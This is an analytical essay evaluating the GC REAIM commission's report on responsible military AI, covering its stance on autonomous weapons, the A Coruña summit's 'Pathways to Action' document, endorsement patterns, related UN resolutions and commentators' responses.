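The report's core recommendations contain no prohibition on autonomous weapons, although the commissioners had the material for a stronger position. They write that a two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the others, is gaining international support, and they cite the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. In its earlier submission to the UN, GC REAIM had also warned that swarms of anti-personnel weapons could become a new category of weapon of mass destruction.

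There is a good case that they should. These weapons are spreading, and states rarely give up a weapon they have come to rely on. The commissioners' examples include a Russian drone, the V2U, that can still attack after losing contact with its operator. A two-tier rule wouldn't have to ban all such weapons. It could exempt the ship-mounted guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, which more than 40 states have used, some since the 1980s. Political difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the commissioners were willing to ask nuclear powers for a binding commitment.

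The report's choice not to put a ban first can also be defended. The group of government experts on autonomous weapons was already working on a text, and the report borrows from its May 2025 draft several times. The commission's own task was to cover military AI more widely. If it had put a ban at the top, most readers would have discussed little else, and governments opposed to a ban might also have dismissed the advice on testing and training. Lawfare made a broader version of this point, that confidence-building measures have come back at a time when treaties and bans are politically hard to create or maintain.

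Some of their evidence would not have supported a ban anyway. They write that "it has been established" that autonomous weapon systems have a "war bias", but their source, a 2024 conference paper by Rivera and colleagues, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, is about language models, not weapons.

Leaving out a total ban was reasonable, but it is harder to see why the commissioners didn't recommend the two-tier approach, which they describe favourably and which would have left many existing systems legal. Core recommendation 1 comes close because it includes a call for detailed rules on unlawful uses of AI, but it doesn't name any use that states should prohibit. Members who had publicly argued for a ban evidently accepted this, and the report contains no indication of what they got in return.

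### The verdict on REAIM

GC REAIM describes the summits as steady progress. The 2023 summit in The Hague raised awareness, the 2024 summit in Seoul developed norms, and the commissioners expected the third summit to turn those norms into practical frameworks. They call this intended result a "Plan for Action" and treat it as the immediate priority.

This account of the documents is roughly accurate. The Seoul text was more specific than the one from The Hague, and slightly more states endorsed it. But the commissioners overstate the novelty of REAIM when they write that military AI first became a subject of international diplomacy in 2023, because states had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. It would be fairer to say that REAIM widened the discussion beyond autonomous weapons.

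The commissioners don't examine whether the summits changed what armed forces do, or whether they influenced the reported use of decision-support systems in Gaza and Ukraine. They could have counted how many endorsing states had written the national strategies or held the legal reviews that the summit documents encouraged, or asked a few defence ministries what they had changed. They also give the number of endorsements without discussing which states were missing. China signed in 2023 but did not endorse the Seoul text, and Russia endorsed neither. Because the process is meant to prevent accidents between major powers, the loss of China's endorsement matters more than the addition of a few smaller states.

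The Commission's members were badly placed to judge REAIM because the Commission was itself part of it. They describe the Commission's creation as "central to this process" and recommend that REAIM become permanent. An outside reviewer might have been just as positive about the documents, but would have had less reason to look no further than them. The peer reviews that the commissioners propose would eventually supply some of the missing evidence, which suggests that they knew it was missing.

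The report gave the third summit's organisers little help with the Plan for Action. The commissioners set no deadlines or targets for the plan and didn't say who would pay for the dialogue or the expert network. In its submission, the Commission had expected Spain to host the summit in September 2025, the month it planned to publish its recommendations. The summit moved to February 2026, which gave governments several months to study the proposals.

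## How have states and analysts responded?

The clearest official response came in February 2026, at the third REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain. In paragraph 4 of the summit's outcome document, "Pathways to Action", the endorsing states "take note" of the Commission's report and its recommendations and single out its emphasis on responsibility by design, risk-based governance, and oversight and accountability throughout a system's life.

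In 2001 the UN General Assembly decided that "takes note of" expresses neither approval nor disapproval, and diplomats generally read the phrase that way outside the UN too. A government could therefore endorse "Pathways to Action", which takes note of the commission's report, and still reject most of its recommendations.

The same states were more receptive to the report's central idea than to the report as a whole. In a later paragraph, they invite governments, companies, researchers and others to develop and promote a "responsible by design" approach, from the earliest planning to decommissioning. In HCSS's *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit* (2026), the Commission's secretariat presents the reference to the report as proof of a "direct contribution" to international policy. The shared phrase makes it likely that the report had some influence. It's harder to credit the Commission with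 the paragraphs on legal reviews and confidence-building measures, since the Seoul Blueprint had already encouraged both.

### How close is it to the "Plan for Action"?

GC REAIM had wanted the summit to agree on a "Plan for Action". This is how the result compares with the main proposals:

| The Commission's proposal | "Pathways to Action" |
|---|---|
| Follow existing law and ethical principles, with detailed rules on unlawful uses | Asks for compliance with existing law and for legal reviews, but names no unlawful uses |
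| A binding commitment to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | Nothing on nuclear weapons |
| National policies that guarantee human responsibility, training and TEVV | Covers all of these, in more detail than anything else |
| A permanent dialogue | Seminars, exercises and a mention of future REAIM hosts, but no permanent body |
| A network of experts with a central hub | Regional centres, knowledge-sharing hubs and lists of contacts, but no central hub |
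| An AI Incidents Agreement | Voluntary confidence-building measures, possibly including crisis communications |

The national provisions are fairly specific. Testers should link each system to the uses for which they have tested it, and certify it where appropriate. Operators should have a structured period to become familiar with a system before they use it in operations. Ministries could appoint a Chief Responsible AI Officer, and investigators could use digital forensics to find out who was accountable for a decision. The endorsing states also warn that AI may advance faster than the methods for checking it, and name artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. The warning is a sensible addition because AI has improved quickly since.

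The list still isn't much of a plan, because it has no budget or deadline and nobody has to report on progress. It begins with an invitation to all stakeholders "as applicable". It recommends that states "consider" risk assessments before deployment, whereas the commissioners wanted standardised ones, and it omits the peer reviews of national readiness that they proposed. The commissioners hadn't set deadlines or a budget either.

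Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu made a similar comparison in *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore. They found that the document included all three of the Commission's guiding principles but only two of the Commission's five core recommendations, those on law and ethics and on national policies. Their count seems right, although the regional centres and contact lists cover a small part of the expert network.

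They think the other three recommendations may not have appealed to states. New international bodies cost money, so governments are wary of creating them, and nuclear-armed states don't want conditions on their arsenals. The second explanation is incomplete, because the United States endorsed the Seoul Blueprint in 2024, when the text did include human control over nuclear weapons.

Tobias Vestner and Simon Cleobury wrote in Just Security before the third summit that China refused to endorse the Blueprint mainly because of that nuclear language. The drafters in A Coruña may have left the subject out to win China back, though that is only a guess. China did not endorse their document either.

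### Which states endorsed it?

On 5 February 2026, the last day of the summit, 35 of the 85 attending states endorsed the document, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report published in Dawn. By July 2026, the Spanish Foreign Ministry's official list, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), had grown to 45 states, still well below the 58 in The Hague and the 63 in Seoul.

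About two-thirds of the 45 states are European. France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom are the only ones with nuclear weapons. All six governments that commented on the Commission's draft are among the 45.

In *Artificial Urgency* (2026), a Just Security article about the summit, Zena Assaad counted 39 endorsements and noted that China, Israel, Russia and the United States had not endorsed the document. According to RSIS, it was the first REAIM outcome document that neither the United States nor China supported.

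Assaad found no official statements from states on their decisions, so the available explanations for the fall in support come from delegates and observers. Several attendees told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitant to sign joint agreements. Harjani and Liu mention the dispute over a possible American annexation of Greenland, and think the summit lost momentum because it was postponed from 2025.

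Another explanation is that the text was more demanding than its predecessors. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. Assaad also links the missing endorsements to the more detailed measures. These measures probably explain some of the hesitation, but they can hardly explain all of it, because the text leaves so much to each government's discretion.

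The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each government would like everyone to show restraint but fears being the only one that does. He concluded from the speed of Russian and Chinese development that the Netherlands and its partners need to make progress with AI themselves, and that work on responsible use has become more urgent.

The best public evidence of American thinking is a UN vote a few months earlier. The United States voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024 but against the next one in November 2025. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American explanation that the text risked "creating a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. "Pathways to Action" creates no such regime, but a government worried about one might well avoid endorsing it.

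### Support from the Commission's own circle

GC REAIM held the report's UN launch on 16 October 2025, during the autumn meetings of the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Izumi Nakamitsu praised the report's practical guidance and accessible explanation of the technology, but said its "real value" would be measured "by the actions it inspires". Nakamitsu also welcomed the proposal for a permanent dialogue, which matched a recommendation from the UN Secretary-General, and urged states to take up the nuclear question in the General Assembly and in reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

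Most of the other praise at the launch came from people with a stake in the report. Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR, who said responsibility by design must be a deliberate choice, was one of the Commission's expert advisers. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, invited feedback and told the audience about a new draft resolution on military AI. The South Korean ambassador, Song Si-jin, thought technology was moving faster than policy could, and concluded that governance should develop gradually and involve more than governments.

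The Netherlands and South Korea have mostly used the report to support diplomatic work they were already doing. They had sponsored the first General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024, before the commissioners finished. The Dutch government promised to continue that effort with South Korea in *Other Disarmament Measures and International Security*, its 2025 statement to the First Committee. Nothing in these statements suggests that either government has rewritten its military's procedures because of the report.

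Australia is a similar case. An article by the Australian Department of Defence (2025) describes how Lieutenant Colonel Adam Hepworth, an army officer with a doctorate in computer science, served on the Commission's advisory group. Hepworth expects the report to play a key role in how armed forces use AI. Brigadier James Davis, who directs the army's planning for future land warfare, welcomed the link with experts in responsible AI and said the army must use more AI or fall behind. The article doesn't mention any rule, contract or test that the army has changed.

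Five of the commissioners presented the report to the full summit in A Coruña. The day before, HCSS and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute, ran a workshop on applying the RACI matrix, a common management tool, to the life of a military AI system. For each task, the matrix sets out who does the work, who answers for the result, who must be consulted and who must be informed. It would help organisations follow the report's instruction to document responsibilities, because they would have to name someone at each handover between developers, buyers and commanders.

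The Commission also held a private meeting on cooperation between defence institutions and scientific centres. Australia, Britain, Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Spain took part. All seven later appeared on the list of endorsing states.

### Votes and talks at the United Nations

The General Assembly approved the Dutch and South Korean draft as resolution 80/58 on 1 December 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the vote as 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. China neither opposed the resolution nor abstained, so a UN process may have a better chance of involving it than REAIM does.

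The resolution is only loosely connected to the Commission's report. In den Bosch promoted the draft at the launch event, but the resolution's main practical result was a three-day meeting in Geneva where, according to the text UNODA quotes, states were to discuss the Secretary-General's report. The Commission had sent the Secretary-General its views while he was preparing that report, so some of its ideas may have arrived indirectly.

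On the same day, the Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The resolution called for humans to keep control and oversight of these systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons. Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted no. RSIS observed that no nuclear-armed state voted in favour, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained.

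The vote looks bad for core recommendation 2, but the resolution was broader. It covered whole command and communications systems, while the Commission asked only for human control over the decision to authorise nuclear use. A government that wants AI to help run its communications network could vote against the resolution and still accept the Commission's narrower rule. But the vote gives no sign that any nuclear-armed state wants a binding rule. Neither the UN's account of the vote nor Klare's mentions the Commission.

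Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls the Geneva meeting of 15–17 June 2026 the first such gathering under UN auspices. The United States did not attend. A few months earlier, its forces had used Maven, an AI targeting system, to help find targets in Iran. Participants considered options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. Russia rejected any binding measure. Many participants insisted that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Participants broadly agreed that more talks would be useful, but reached no consensus on what else to do next. Klare doesn't mention the Commission's report here either.

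Those talks are now going ahead. On 30 October 2026 the First Committee adopted a resolution that provides for structured dialogues on military AI in Geneva in 2027 and 2028, SIPRI reports. This is the closest states have come to the permanent dialogue in core recommendation 4, but the dialogues are planned for only two years, and the commissioners wanted companies and civil society to take part alongside governments. SIPRI doesn't link the resolution to the report, and the Secretary-General had also recommended a dialogue, so the Commission can claim at most part of the credit.

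States have discussed autonomous weapons separately. On 21 November 2026, parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They did not decide whether it would be binding. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, but the convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. Nakamitsu called the outcome a significant achievement, but also said the glass was either half full or half empty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

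ABC News' account does not mention the Commission, which is unsurprising because the core recommendations cover so little about these weapons. The commissioners did think the two-tier approach was gaining support, and talks over the next two years will test whether it was gaining support among the governments that matter most.

### What analysts have argued

Direct reviews of the report are scarce. The closest is a commentary by Harjani and Liu, which is mainly about the summit. They compare the report's recommendations with what states accepted but don't assess the recommendations' merits. Most other writers mention the report in passing or not at all, and argue about REAIM or military AI in general.

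Assaad's *Artificial Urgency* is the most favourable response. It credits the summit with a pragmatic outcome document that "echoes many of the recommendations" in the Commission's report, and takes the similarity as a sign that international opinion is starting to move away from hype. This may overstate how independent the two texts were. The Commission advised REAIM, its members presented the report at the summit, and the endorsing states cite it, so some agreement was almost guaranteed.

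Assaad mainly criticises the pressure on armed forces to buy AI quickly. Assaad argues that people make decisions about technology at every stage of its development, within limits of money, time and engineering, and that slow procurement gives them opportunities to ask questions and check that a system is fit for service. Panellists at the summit's opening session recommended a shorter process so that armed forces could keep up with AI. Assaad thinks this would remove the checks, and that marketing produces the fear of falling behind.

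Assaad's argument about checks is persuasive, and it supports the Commission's view that responsibility has to start before a system reaches its users. The claim that the urgency is fabricated is much weaker. AI has improved very quickly, and a military that takes ten years to buy software will get an obsolete product. It is harder to shorten the paperwork without also shortening the tests, and neither Assaad nor the commissioners explain in detail how to do that.

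Michael Horowitz, one of the commissioners, is more worried that diplomacy will lose touch with what armed forces do. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations shortly after the summit, he and Kahn argue that militaries want to learn how to use AI safely and effectively, while diplomats concentrate on risks and restrictions. They warn that if the two groups drift apart, states will deploy AI under a patchwork of policies and miss the chance to learn from each other's experience.

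Horowitz and Lauren Kahn want middle powers to take REAIM forward without worrying too much about how far the United States and China participate. The Netherlands and South Korea, both middle powers, created REAIM, and it could take over some training and support for smaller states from a separate American-led declaration on military AI. Harjani and Liu agree that middle powers could sustain the process, but they are concerned about the loss of endorsements. They also think a fourth summit, which had no announced host when they wrote, should work on implementation instead of producing another document.

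The article is the closest any commissioner has come to replying to this criticism, though it doesn't mention the Commission or its report. It answers the criticism well on procurement and training, which Singapore or Spain can improve whatever the United States does. It doesn't help with nuclear weapons or an incidents agreement, because a promise of restraint between middle powers does nothing to prevent an accident between American and Chinese forces. At the UN launch, Horowitz had predicted that every state should be able to support the report's practical recommendations. Four months later, most of the states at the summit had not endorsed a document that only took note of them, although some may have had reasons unrelated to its content.

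Observers also disagree about whether having so many forums helps. Some blamed the General Assembly's work on military AI for drawing states away from REAIM. Harjani and Liu reject this, pointing out that the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the UN resolutions to bring ideas from the summits to more governments. After the Geneva meeting, Vestner and Cleobury returned to the question in *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. They suggest that the UN exchanges could grow into a single forum for military AI and related subjects, though the existing patchwork of forums and the great powers' reluctance would make this difficult. A single forum would suit small foreign ministries, which can't send experts to every meeting. But if it worked by consensus, as the talks on autonomous weapons do, it would give opponents one place to block progress.

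Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun raise a different problem in their SIPRI essay, which is about REAIM and the UN rather than the report. Governments want companies involved because they build and understand the systems. But even if states insist that only they take decisions, officials who depend on the industry for information may not judge independently. Blanchard and Bruun call this danger regulatory capture. It applies directly to the Commission's proposal for a dialogue open to industry. The report's call for national expertise is only a partial answer, because a defence ministry that needs outside help to understand a model will often get it from the company selling the model.
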